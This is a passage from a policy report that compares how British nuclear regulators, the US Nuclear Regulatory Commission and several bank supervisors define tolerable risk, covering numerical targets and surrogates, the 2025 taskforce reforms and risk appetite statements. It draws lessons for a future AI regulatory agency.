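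ONR did not use the same calculation to set its dose objective for workers. Dividing the broadly acceptable risk of one in a million by 4% per sievert gives 0.025 mSv, which ONR considered well below what was reasonably practicable for people who routinely work with radiation. It set their objective at 1 mSv instead, which carries a risk of about 4 in 100,000, or forty times the broadly acceptable figure. ONR therefore kept the formula's result only where plants could achieve it.

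### The taskforce's case against the targets

Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in February 2025, and the economist John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, led it. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), appeared in November with 47 recommendations. The report blamed regulation for much of the cost of British nuclear projects and proposed a "radical reset". It also argued that regulators and operators are averse to risk because the system punishes them for failure but cannot reward them for success.

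Fingleton compared the 0.02 mSv objective with the 2.7 mSv that the average person in Britain receives each year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. One transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the objective. The argument is fair, since HSE had defended its own figure by comparing it with an everyday risk, but it is weakened because people living near a power station, unlike airline passengers, do not choose their exposure. The linear model also implies that 2.7 mSv carries a risk of death of about 1 in 7,400 a year, which is above HSE's limit for the public. People evidently live with that risk, but it does not follow that they would let a company add to it.

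Another complaint was that guidance had in effect become a set of requirements. Defenders of the objectives say they are only a guide to when inspectors should stop. Fingleton replied that the same document describes them as reflecting "modern safety standards and expectations", and that both operators and inspectors treat them as targets. There is independent evidence that operators do. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* compared the UK EPR's risks with the Basic Safety Objectives because HSE guidance had suggested that meeting them could support the case that risks were ALARP.

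Fingleton also objected that the targets had become stricter over time. In 2006 the regulator cut the objective from 2 mSv to 1 mSv for employees who work with radiation, and from 0.5 mSv to 0.1 mSv for other employees. It did this to match a fall in average doses across the industry, although estimates of the danger had not changed significantly. By doing better than the standard, operators had in effect made it stricter. This criticism does not apply to the 0.02 mSv figure, which had stayed the same since 1992.

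Fingleton found a similar ratchet in "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods that companies use to show that risks are ALARP. If the newest plant has a feature that goes beyond what the risk justifies, and inspectors treat it as good practice, they expect it of the next plant too.

The main reactor example was the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is standard for that type of reactor. Some inspectors objected, citing a rule at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, that limited the height of lifts to 30 centimetres. The alternatives included two lifting systems, major changes to the building, and a ramp that needed a 230-metre-long structure. Fingleton judged these grossly disproportionate and in some cases more dangerous. ONR eventually accepted the original design,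 after considerable delay and expense.

Another example came from a disused reactor at Winfrith in Dorset, where an approved plan for removing asbestos was withdrawn because the regulator changed. The operator had to obtain a licence that its contractor already held. The work did not change, but the year's delay cost about £8.5 million. This was a failure of coordination between regulators and has little to do with numerical targets.

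In a third case, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, successfully argued for less onerous earthquake protection than usual at a new facility, saving about £94 million and nine months. Fingleton took this as evidence that regulators can accept a proportionate argument when someone makes one. It also suggests that some of the excess caution came from operators who never challenged the usual expectations.

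These cases make it plausible that guidance hardens into requirements, but they don't show how often this happens. Fingleton kept the evidence behind the case studies unpublished so that contributors could speak openly. The chapter on risk asserts that the dose targets have substantial costs but does not estimate them, and none of its reactor examples depended on the 0.02 mSv objective.

### Who should define tolerable risk

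Recommendations 5 to 8 deal with risk and proportionality. Recommendation 5 would return safety cases to their original purpose of helping operators run a plant safely, rather than mainly satisfying a regulator. Recommendation 7 asks regulators to review their numerical targets and guidance, and Recommendation 8 concerns the meaning of gross disproportion.

Recommendation 6 would make the government, rather than regulators, responsible for defining tolerable risk in the nuclear sector. Fingleton argued that the definition is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity, and that regulators had made it only because ministers had failed to. Unlike a regulator deciding on one plant, a government can take account of the carbon emissions the plant would avoid, which Fingleton put at up to 4.8 million tonnes a year for each reactor at Hinkley Point C. HSE had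 acknowledged in 2001 that it would be proper for government to consider such matters.

Ministers would then direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". Fingleton did not propose a full safe harbour, a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP. At present, an inspector may stop seeking further reductions in risk at the Basic Safety Objective, but the operator may not. Under the direction, an operator that reached the government's figure could normally stop too. The taskforce would thus replace a guideline that had come to be treated as a requirement with a looser number that had legal backing.

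The review is also less clear about who has authority than Recommendation 6 suggests. It proposes a Commission for Nuclear Regulation to take the most important decisions, and lists "defining acceptable levels of risk to workers, the public, and the environment" among the Commission's possible tasks. Ministers might define the terms and leave the figures to the Commission, but the review does not say so. It also insists that nobody outside ONR should intervene in its safety decisions. An AI law that let ministers set the limit and an agency set the tests would need to separate the two roles more clearly, because whoever converts a limit into a test can change how strict the limit is.

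### Objections

ONR's best defence is in its own principles, which describe the targets, apart from the two dose limits, as approximate guidelines with no legal status. The principles also expressly allow an operator to stop before reaching a Basic Safety Objective if going further is not reasonably practicable. On this view, the people who misuse the numbers are at fault, and changing the numbers will not solve the problem. Like HSE's similar defence of its limits, this defence describes the text accurately, but a regulator that knows how companies read its guidance bears some responsibility for the result.

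39 Essex Chambers note that ONR has discretion over which licence conditions are necessary or desirable. A ministerial direction could bind ONR, but it would presumably not stop a court from asking whether an operator could reasonably have done more, because the duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is in an Act of Parliament.

Some critics of the linear model think that it overstates the danger of low doses and that radiation does no harm below a certain dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie British radiation law, acknowledges the uncertainty but supports the model as the best available basis for policy. It also cautions against predicting deaths by adding up very low doses across a population, a method Target 9 depends on. If ONR stopped counting deaths from the lowest doses, many accidents would fall below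 the threshold of 100 deaths, and the limit on catastrophe would loosen even though the figure of 1 in 100,000 stayed the same.

In nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex reject the whole programme. They argue that it rests on assumption, plays down safety risks and never compares nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They suspect that a less visible motive is to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. Their point about alternatives is a strong one, because the taskforce took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given but wanted its benefits to influence how much risk the public should tolerate. Those benefits depend on what would otherwise supply the electricity, and Fingleton's estimate of avoided emissions assumes gas would.

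### The government's response

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) agreed that 0.02 mSv was overly conservative and promised that an independent expert panel would define the terms of HSE's framework for the nuclear sector by June 2026. The panel would not reconsider the linear model, the legal dose limits or the framework itself. The government nevertheless complained that the objective led regulators to impose upgrades with "no health benefits". That claim is hard to reconcile with the linear model, under which every reduction in dose brings some benefit, however slight.

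The government's response was also more cautious than Recommendation 6. It asked regulators to implement the panel's advice "as appropriate" rather than directing them to, and reserved the right to act if the outcome fell short. It promised to define gross disproportion in legislation, with a consultation by summer 2026 and final changes by the end of that year. Parliament would then have a say on a term the courts have left open since 1949. The government also plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further growth, climate and national security goals, so the regulator would weigh some of the benefits that Fingleton had assigned to ministers.

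Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, wrote to the industry and its regulators at the same time. According to evidence given to the UK Parliament, she asked how they would "increase their risk appetite within the law". For a regulator, that could mean tolerating more radiation risk to the public, or it could mean increasing its institutional risk appetite by accepting more mistakes of its own in return for faster decisions. ONR's reply in September, as described in World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), covered new coordinating groups, clearer guidance and a more flexible approach to assessing designs, but none of these commits ONR to a stated rate of error.

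### The revised principles

ONR had begun to rewrite its principles before the taskforce finished. In September 2025 it announced a review and planned to publish the result in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025). It first replaced its two guides for inspectors on safety cases with one (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). It then released a draft of the full principles on 27 July, and the consultation closed on 18 September.

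ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) renames the targets "risk indicators" and the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels". ONR hopes the new names will stop operators from treating the figures as goals. The draft also says inspectors should not seek improvements when the risk is below the objective, provided the estimate of risk is credible, whereas the old principles said only that they need not. ONR merged Targets 5 and 7 but left both frequencies for accidents with 100 or more deaths unchanged.

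Several of the dose figures did change:

| Yearly dose at which ONR stops pressing for improvements | 1992 | 2014 | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who work with radiation | 2 mSv | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Other employees on the site | 0.5 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Members of the public off the site | 0.02 mSv | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

The draft reverses the 2006 cut for other employees, restoring the 1992 figure, and raises the figure for the public fivefold. ONR (2026) said it had considered the doses people might receive around nuclear sites, how accurately instruments can measure them, and existing and modern designs. The new public figure is still a tenth of the legal limit, and Fingleton reported that operators in Canada and Japan typically plan for public doses of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv.

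However, ONR's reasons concern what plants emit and what instruments can detect, not how much risk people will accept. At 5% per sievert, a dose of 0.1 mSv carries a 1 in 200,000 risk of death a year. The draft still puts the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million and describes the Regulatory Focus Level as that boundary. The two figures no longer agree unless ONR changes the conversion rate. The objectives fell in 2006 because the industry's doses had fallen, and they would rise in 2026 after political pressure over cost. New evidence about the danger of radiation did not account for either change. An auditor could have detected this drift only because ONR had published the original derivation, which is a good reason for an AI agency to publish its own.

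The wider programme is behind schedule. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The promised definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. ONR said in July that it would update its risk framework after receiving the expert panel's findings, and its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gave December as the target for publishing the final principles. Neither the panel's report nor the final principles appeared to be public in early December. If ONR publishes in December and the panel has not reported by then, ONR will again have chosen the numbers itself.

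## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: safety goals and measurable substitutes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, adopted safety goals in 1986 that would limit a reactor's added risk of death to 0.1% of the risk people already face. Nobody can observe whether a plant meets such a goal, so NRC staff estimate how often an accident would damage a reactor's core or release a large amount of radioactive material, and use these estimates as surrogates. An AI agency that set a limit on catastrophic harm would also need surrogates, and the NRC's experience shows how hard they are to choose.

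### From Three Mile Island to a policy statement

American law requires "adequate protection" of public health from reactors, but Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. For two decades they relied on cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and never stated how much risk remained. They had no method for estimating it until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months of the accident, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel that reviews the NRC's work, called for numerical goals, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The president's commission of inquiry also told the NRC to set out its safety philosophy more clearly.

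The committee's 1980 trial version was more ambitious than the policy that followed. It paired an upper limit with a stricter goal, much as British nuclear targets do, and covered reactor damage, risks to individuals and total deaths. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so it proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for nuclear power and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave slightly more weight to accidents that killed many people quickly.

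The commissioners who head the NRC did not adopt the limits on total deaths or the extra weight for large accidents. They published their own proposal in 1982, began trying out a revised version in 1983 without using it in licensing, and issued the final policy statement in August 1986. The statement has two qualitative goals. The first is that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a plant. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to other risks.

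### The 0.1% objectives

Two quantitative objectives define "significant" numerically. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year. The accident objective is then:

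0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 1 in 2 million a year

Industry guidance for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, sets the cancer objective at 2 in a million a year. This implies that 2 in 1,000 people die of cancer annually.

Both figures are close to the 1 in a million risk that Britain's HSE considers broadly acceptable, and far below HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. The Commission did not treat its figures as tolerability limits. It said that a risk above the 0.1% ratio would not necessarily be significant, and that the ratio was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern. The Commission based this on its judgement of what would reassure people, not on evidence of what they would accept. A ratio also permits more risk when its baseline rises. If the accident death rate rose to 7 in 10,000, perhaps because of more road deaths, the objective would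 loosen by 40% even though reactors had not become any more useful.

### Replacing a goal that nobody can observe

If 5,000 people lived within a mile of a plant that barely met the accident objective, they could expect one prompt death in 400 years. A record with no prompt deaths would therefore be very weak evidence that the plant met the objective.

The Commission first proposed to use the frequency of a "large release" of radioactive material as a surrogate, with a ceiling of 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It did not define "large", and its staff spent years trying to. One candidate was a release big enough to cause a prompt death outside the site. In 1993 the staff concluded that any definition, combined with 1 in a million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop working on one.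 The advisory committee had warned against this kind of mismatch, and wanted each surrogate to be consistent with the goal above it, simpler, understandable to the public and not so conservative that it amounted to a new policy.

The surrogates that lasted were core damage frequency, with a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and large early release frequency, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000. A release counts as early if it happens before people nearby can evacuate effectively. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, introduced the term "large early release frequency" in 1995, and the NRC put both measures into draft guidance in 1997.

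The figures fit together if the containment building fails to prevent a large early release in no more than one core damage accident in ten:

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

To get from there to the accident objective, the average person within a mile must have no more than a 1-in-20 chance of prompt death from such a release:

1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000

NRC staff had used existing risk assessments to choose 1 in 100,000 as the value that would ensure the objective was met. Setting separate figures for the core and the containment also discourages designers from justifying a weak containment by claiming that the core is very reliable. AI developers' capability thresholds are also surrogates, but an agency would need similar multipliers to connect them to a limit on deaths, such as the chance that someone misuses a dangerous capability and the chance that the attempt succeeds.

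With 100 reactors, the benchmark frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year means one core damage accident a century on average, and about a one in three chance of at least one over 40 years. Yet the 1986 statement committed the Commission to seeking "reasonable assurance" that no such accident would occur at an American plant.

### How analysts estimate the frequencies

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with events that could lead to an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and follows each through the failures that would have to come next. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts, and engineers restore power before the core overheats nine times out of ten. If the generators fail independently, the yearly frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

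1/20 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 2 million

Now suppose that contaminated fuel or a flood also disables both generators together once in 1,000 attempts. The frequency rises elevenfold, to about 1 in 180,000. (All these figures are invented.) Analysts add up the frequencies of the sequences to get the core damage frequency. They then estimate how much radioactive material would escape the containment and, in a full assessment, how many people it would harm.

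Some inputs to a risk estimate come from failure records, while others depend on models and expert judgement. The advisory committee warned in 1987 of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict" risk, partly because an analysis will always leave something out. The Commission asked for mean estimates and an account of the uncertainty. A mean gives weight to pessimistic possibilities. If analysts thought frequencies of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 equally likely, the mean would be about 1 in 2,000. But a mean cannot correct for accident sequences that the analysis omitted.

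### How the figures enter decisions

The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and no plant loses its licence merely for exceeding one of these figures. The agency presumes that a plant which complies with its regulations provides adequate protection, and in 1990 the Commission ruled that risk assessments were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, noted that the 1986 statement was not a regulation but had influenced several of the agency's actions, mainly its guidelines for analysing new requirements.

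Those guidelines apply when the NRC wants an existing plant to do more than adequate protection requires. The agency must show that the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. A reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year clearly qualifies as substantial, and staff give smaller reductions more scrutiny. In Britain, by contrast, a company that declines to make an improvement must show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

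The surrogates also apply when operators ask to change a plant's design or procedures. Under the 1997 draft guidance, the operator of a plant above either figure should propose only changes that do not increase that risk. Operators produce the risk estimates themselves. By 1995 most American operators had carried out probabilistic risk assessments, but their quality varied. A low estimate gives an operator more flexibility, so operators have an incentive to underestimate risk. An AI agency that relied on developers' calculations would face the same problem.

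For new reactors, manufacturers and utilities adopted a stricter aim of 1 in 100,000 for core damage. The Commission welcomed this in 1990 but refused to make it a requirement. It thus avoided the kind of ratcheting up of requirements that Fingleton later criticised in Britain.

### Predicted and observed core damage

By late 2026 the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000, they should have had about two core damage accidents. The actual number depends on what one counts:

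| What one counts | Number | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi (2011) | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents, including three at Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same five, plus partial melting at Fermi 1 in the United States, Lucens in Switzerland and twice at Saint-Laurent in France | 9 | 1 in 2,200 |

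Analysts who leave out the last group argue that Fermi 1 and Lucens were early or experimental designs and that only a little fuel melted at Saint-Laurent. Those who include it reply that a core damage frequency should cover partial damage too, and that leaving out prototypes makes the record look better than it is. Whether the count is three or five depends on whether the three Fukushima reactors count as one event or three. A single tsunami disabled them all, so they are not three independent tests of the estimates. But an assessment that treats each reactor alone will miss the danger of several failing together.

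Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible with the benchmark. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and accidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about 32%. At 1 in 100,000, it would be about 1 in 900, so the lower frequency is very unlikely to be the average for the reactors that have run. It could still be right for new designs, which account for few of those years. The American record is even less conclusive, with one such accident at a large plant in about 5,000 reactor-years.

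Defenders of the estimates add that the NRC would not have licensed Chernobyl's design, and that operators made improvements after each accident. Critics answer that in all three accidents the plant's designers or operators had underestimated something, whether confused staff, disabled safety systems or the height of a wave. Both arguments have force, but if analysts removed every accident whose cause engineers had since fixed, the rate would be zero whatever the real danger. The record supports 1 in 10,000 as a rough order of magnitude, and even that took several hundred reactors and many decades to establish. A national limit on AI catastrophe of 1 in 100,000 a year would be harder to test, because each calendar year would add only one year of evidence.

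### What the goals leave out

The objectives limit the risk to an average individual but not the total number of deaths. The advisory committee said in 1985 that the cancer objective was "not a societal risk goal" because it ignored how many people were exposed. A plant that added a cancer death risk of 2 in a million a year would meet the objective whether it exposed 10,000 residents, who could expect one extra death in 50 years, or a million, who could expect two every year. The objective also excludes cancers among people more than 10 miles away. The Commission originally proposed 50 miles but chose the smaller area because most of the significant exposure would occur there. This also kept distant, lightly exposed residents from lowering the average.

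The goals also omit land contamination. The Fukushima accident caused no prompt deaths from radiation, so it would register almost no harm under the accident objective, although more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. NRC (1998), a staff paper on revising the goals, had already cited Chernobyl as evidence that environmental damage could be a major effect on society. In 2000, however, the staff advised against a numerical goal because they could not predict contamination far from a plant well enough. They suggested a qualitative statement instead, but in 2001 the Commission declined to issue a revised policy, preferring that the staff concentrate on other reforms.

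The question returned after Fukushima, when most of the advisory committee wanted the agency to explore broader changes, which could have included a policy on property damage. In 2013 the Commission chose only to update its guidance on costs and benefits, saying that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as adequate protection of health. That ranking is defensible, but it does not explain why there should be no goal at all for land. Uncertainty is also a weak reason for having no such goal, since the Commission had set health objectives despite large uncertainties.

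The goals also exclude sabotage because the Commission saw no basis for measuring its likelihood, though it promised to do everything necessary to keep the risk very low. An AI agency that copied this exclusion would leave out the deliberate use of a model to build a weapon, one of the main harms the agency exists to prevent.

Two further gaps concern how operators run a plant. First, the advisory committee wanted a measure of operating quality but had none to propose, and the Commission accepted that operation was vital but could not quantify it in the same way. Second, annual averages can hide brief periods of high risk, such as maintenance that leaves a reactor with less cooling water than usual. The NRC's 1998 paper suggested a separate numerical goal for these periods, but the 1986 statement remains unchanged.

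### The rules of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency was already writing new rules for advanced reactors in response to a 2019 Act. The old surrogates can fit these designs poorly. For example, core damage frequency has no obvious meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid. In March 2026 the Commission approved the new rules as Part 53, a voluntary alternative route to a licence, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). They took effect on 29 April.

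Part 53 gives probabilistic risk assessment a central role, but applicants propose their own risk measures and corresponding performance levels, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) adds that they must show an appropriate level of safety and several layers of defence. The NRC changed its proposal on health objectives before finishing the rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. The 1986 goals remain a reference point because the Commission said in 2020 that its policy on applying them set an acceptable minimum standard for new reactors. Letting applicants choose the measures suits unfamiliar designs, but it makes plants harder to compare and gives the regulator more to check. AI developers that write their own thresholds create the same problems.

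In July 2026 the NRC proposed, in *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, to drop the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which is similar to Britain's ALARP duty. Trump's order had told it to reconsider both this duty and the linear no-threshold model. The agency found no accepted replacement for a linear model, so it would keep one, along with the general dose limits, but would let operators apply for higher public limits case by case. It argued that ALARA had no clear stopping point and had led operators to spend far more on reducing doses than the NRC's own valuation justified. The proposal would instead require progressively stronger precautions at fixed dose levels, saving industry an estimated $9.5 million a year. No final rule appeared to be public in early December. The complaint about stopping points is reasonable,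 but the dose limits were not designed to protect people on their own. American workers may receive 50 mSv a year, which at ONR's rate of 4% per sievert carries a 1-in-500 risk of death, twice the maximum HSE tolerates for workers in any industry.

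## Bank supervisors: statements about the agency's own failures

HSE, ONR and the NRC publish numbers for the dangers of the activities they regulate, but not for the chance that they will miss something or act too late. A few financial authorities have written statements about their own failures. Canada's bank supervisor and the European Central Bank (ECB) have working frameworks, and an American supervisor had one but stopped using it. All three relied on words such as "low" and "moderate" much more than on figures, so an AI agency could borrow their structure but would find few numbers to copy.

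### Supervisory risk

Bank supervisors check whether banks are sound and press them to fix weaknesses before the banks fail. Balan and Zamil trace supervisory risk, the risk of failing at this job, partly to internal causes, such as poor methods or staff afraid to escalate a problem. Other causes are outside the supervisor's control, such as a small budget, weak legal powers or political pressure. No supervisor can eliminate this risk, and trying to would do harm, because constant intervention would make it harder for banks to lend.

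Balan and Zamil distinguish litigation risk, the chance that early action will be challenged in court, from accountability risk, the chance that the supervisor will have to answer for late or weak action. A supervisor that insists on never losing in court must wait for stronger evidence while the bank's problems grow. A statement that declared a low appetite for both risks would therefore give staff contradictory instructions. Informal pressure, such as a private warning, partly resolves this conflict because a supervisor can apply it before it has a case that would hold up in court.

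The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has experienced accountability risk itself. In May 2023 the European Court of Auditors published a critical review of its supervision, *EU supervision of banks' credit risk* (2023). According to Mediaconnect's copy of the press release, *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement*, the auditors found that the ECB did not escalate enough when a bank's credit risk stayed high and its controls stayed weak. For the riskiest banks, it consistently chose requirements at the bottom of its own preset ranges. The auditors also criticised its shortage of staff. Part of their evidence came from 2021, before the ECB had adopted its tolerance framework, so they could not compare its conduct with a stated tolerance for delay.

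### What Canada's supervisor will accept

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's federally regulated banks, insurers and pension plans. It created the post of Chief Strategy and Risk Officer in 2022 and published a risk appetite statement on 11 May 2023. The statement covers the whole organisation, including its strategy, internal operations and supervision of banks.

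OSFI rates its tolerance for its own failures on a four-level scale from "very low" to "high", based on how much damage a failure could do. It may have a moderate tolerance for missing a problem at a minor institution, but it has a very low tolerance for failures that could affect the whole financial system. To apply these levels, it sorts institutions into five tiers by size, complexity and the likely effect of their collapse, and examines those in the top three tiers in more detail.

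OSFI's public summary, *Refining how we approach risk*, is more candid than most documents of this type. OSFI explains that it cannot realistically intervene on every risk, so it will accept "the orderly failure of a regulated institution" but has a low appetite for a surprise failure. The distinction between orderly and surprise failures makes sense in banking because a supervisor that sees a failure coming can arrange for other banks to take over the deposits. It would be less useful for an AI agency, since advance warning of an engineered pandemic helps only if someone can still stop it.

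OSFI also declares a "high appetite for early intervention". The wording is slightly odd, because early intervention is an action, not a risk. OSFI's staff may make decisions "based on imperfect information", and the risk it accepts is that they will sometimes be wrong. Its risk chief, Angie Radiskovic, defended this preference for early intervention in *The regulator that troubleshoots first, asks questions later*.

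OSFI has no appetite for two risks, a material breach of confidentiality and regulatory capture, whether "real or perceived". Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. OSFI concedes that having no appetite for a risk is often impractical, and it clearly is for perceived capture, because an agency cannot control what people perceive.

### From the statement to daily decisions

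A supervisor needs some way to tell whether it is keeping to its statement. Balan and Zamil's examples of key risk indicators that could help include how many days a bank has overrun the deadline for fixing a problem, the share of serious problems still unresolved, and how often the same problem returns. At OSFI, supervisors may lower their tolerance in response to such figures, but none of the figures triggers action automatically. Three years after publishing its statement, OSFI was still developing the indicators, along with grids of scenarios to help its divisions interpret the statement's wording consistently.

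Each OSFI division assesses its own risks and controls. At quarterly meetings, OSFI compares these assessments with what its leaders expect. If they don't match, it follows up or changes the assessment. Teams that do not supervise banks check whether supervisors' judgements match the stated appetite. OSFI began to revise the statement after three years, partly because Parliament had given it new duties on national security and integrity.

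OSFI has one numerical boundary. It rates each deposit-taking institution on an eight-point scale, and Wealth Professional's *OSFI sharpens escalation playbook for Canadian banks and wealth arms* reported that ratings of 1 to 4 are within its risk tolerance. Higher ratings lead to formal stages of intervention. Under its *Guide to Intervention for Federally Regulated Deposit-Taking Institutions (DTI)*, OSFI may act sooner, "in line with its risk appetite", if an institution's troubles could spread. But the scale measures a bank's condition, not how often OSFI misjudges one, so a failing bank wrongly rated 3 would count as within tolerance until it collapsed.

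The statement has also influenced policy on fines. OSFI announced that it would penalise lower levels of negligence and harm than before, citing its appetite for early intervention, according to Investment Executive's *OSFI takes tougher stance on fines, AI risk*.

More recently, OSFI's head, Peter Routledge, argued for accepting more risk from new banks. He pointed out that no federally regulated deposit-taker had failed in Canada since 1996, while more than 500 had failed in the United States. He concluded that OSFI "could adjust its risk appetite with regards to new entrants", Investment Executive reported. British nuclear regulators had responded to good results in the opposite way, tightening their dose objectives because the industry's doses had fallen. Routledge's inference is weak because the United States has many more banks, and a clean record under strict entry rules is poor evidence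 of what would happen under looser ones. Still, because the appetite is public, outsiders can see that OSFI is changing it and argue about the reason.

### What European supervisors may leave unexamined

The ECB's supervisors tended to examine everything, because they saw complete coverage as a mark of quality and feared blame for anything they missed. This spread their effort thinly. The ECB's risk tolerance framework, introduced in 2023, allows them to leave some things unexamined.

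Under the framework described in the ECB's *Supervisors’ risk tolerance* (2023), the ECB's Supervisory Board decides each year which risks matter most across the banking system. The team responsible for a bank then judges how relevant each risk is to that bank. Together, these judgements determine which parts of the bank's regular review get a full examination, which get a lighter one and which can wait for a later year. A team might postpone its review of property lending at a bank that does little of it, and spend the time on the bank's outdated computer systems.

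The ECB prefers the word "tolerance", which fits this purpose because its supervisors cannot examine everything and must decide how much risk to leave in place. The practical difference from OSFI is that the ECB's framework covers only what to examine. Separate guidance governs when supervisors should escalate a problem, and the ECB has no written appetite for legal risk. Its leaders have signalled that they will accept more court challenges in return for earlier action, but outsiders could not hold them to that signal.

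At the ECB, senior managers take responsibility for decisions about priorities, so that a team is not blamed if something it reasonably postponed later goes wrong. Dashboards show which teams are taking on too much, and an independent unit that reports to the head of the Supervisory Board challenges those teams. The unit also compares teams with each other, because more discretion makes it easier for supervisors to treat similar banks differently.

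In a pilot, teams that used the framework gave higher priority to the most relevant risks, and checks found no loss of consistency between banks. The ECB published no figures from the pilot. The pilot showed that supervisors were willing to leave things out, but it would take years to find out whether they left out the right things.

### An American statement that fell out of use

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, released its statement earlier than either, in April 2016 (OCC 2016). It set "boundaries of acceptable levels of risk" in the agency's own operations, and Thomas Curry, then the Comptroller, said it would give managers and employees clearer signposts. The statement covered nine categories of risk, including supervision, technology, reputation and law, on a scale of low, medium and high. Orrick's *OCC Releases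 Risk Appetite Statement* (2016) summarised the approach as largely conservative. For instance, the OCC had a low appetite for the risk that its supervision would not ensure that banks managed their risks soundly. According to Shearman & Sterling, it would accept more risk in some areas so that it could adapt to banks' changing needs.

In the OCC's revised *Enterprise Risk Appetite Statement* (2019), the overall appetite had become "Moderate". The OCC did not explain the change in the document, but it did define each level more fully. A low appetite meant the agency preferred not to trade an objective off against others, while a moderate one meant it would do so in certain circumstances, with sound justification.

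The entries under these levels gave staff little guidance. The OCC defined a high appetite but assigned no entries to it. It listed regulatory capture as a low-appetite risk in five of the nine categories. Some entries were not risks, such as "exercising sound judgment and discretion", for which the OCC had a moderate appetite. The OCC had a low appetite for failing to spot emerging risks and a moderate appetite for risks in how it allocated resources. But an examiner could not learn from the statement what to do when a shortage of examiners made the agency more likely to miss emerging risks. The statement had no indicators and set no consequences for exceeding a level.

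Senior OCC supervisors told Balan and Zamil that the agency no longer uses the statement to guide its internal governance. The OCC does not appear to have publicly explained why. The vagueness of the entries and changes in leadership may have contributed, but nothing on record confirms either.

### A central bank's own operations

The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA), which does not supervise banks, publishes its appetite for risks in its own work. Its *Risk and Compliance Management Framework* (2026) uses four levels: none, limited, balanced and high. The RBA has no appetite for wilful or negligent breaches of the law, and a limited appetite for badly designed policy. Its appetite for financial risk ranges from limited to high, because a central bank sometimes has to risk market losses to carry out monetary policy. It also has a high appetite for risk in research and in computer models that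 staff use to explore early ideas.

These differences make the statement more useful than a general declaration of caution, because staff can see where the RBA wants them to experiment. But the statement largely leaves out the decisions that affect the public most, those about interest rates and the payments system, because separate boards oversee the risks in those decisions.

The RBA's Governance Board approves the statement and receives regular reports on whether the bank is keeping within it, which was the Governor's job until March 2025, according to the bank's *Risk Management Policy* (2025). Departments manage their own risks, a risk department challenges them, and internal auditors test a sample of the controls. The RBA supports its tolerances with quantitative metrics but leaves the figures out of its published summary.

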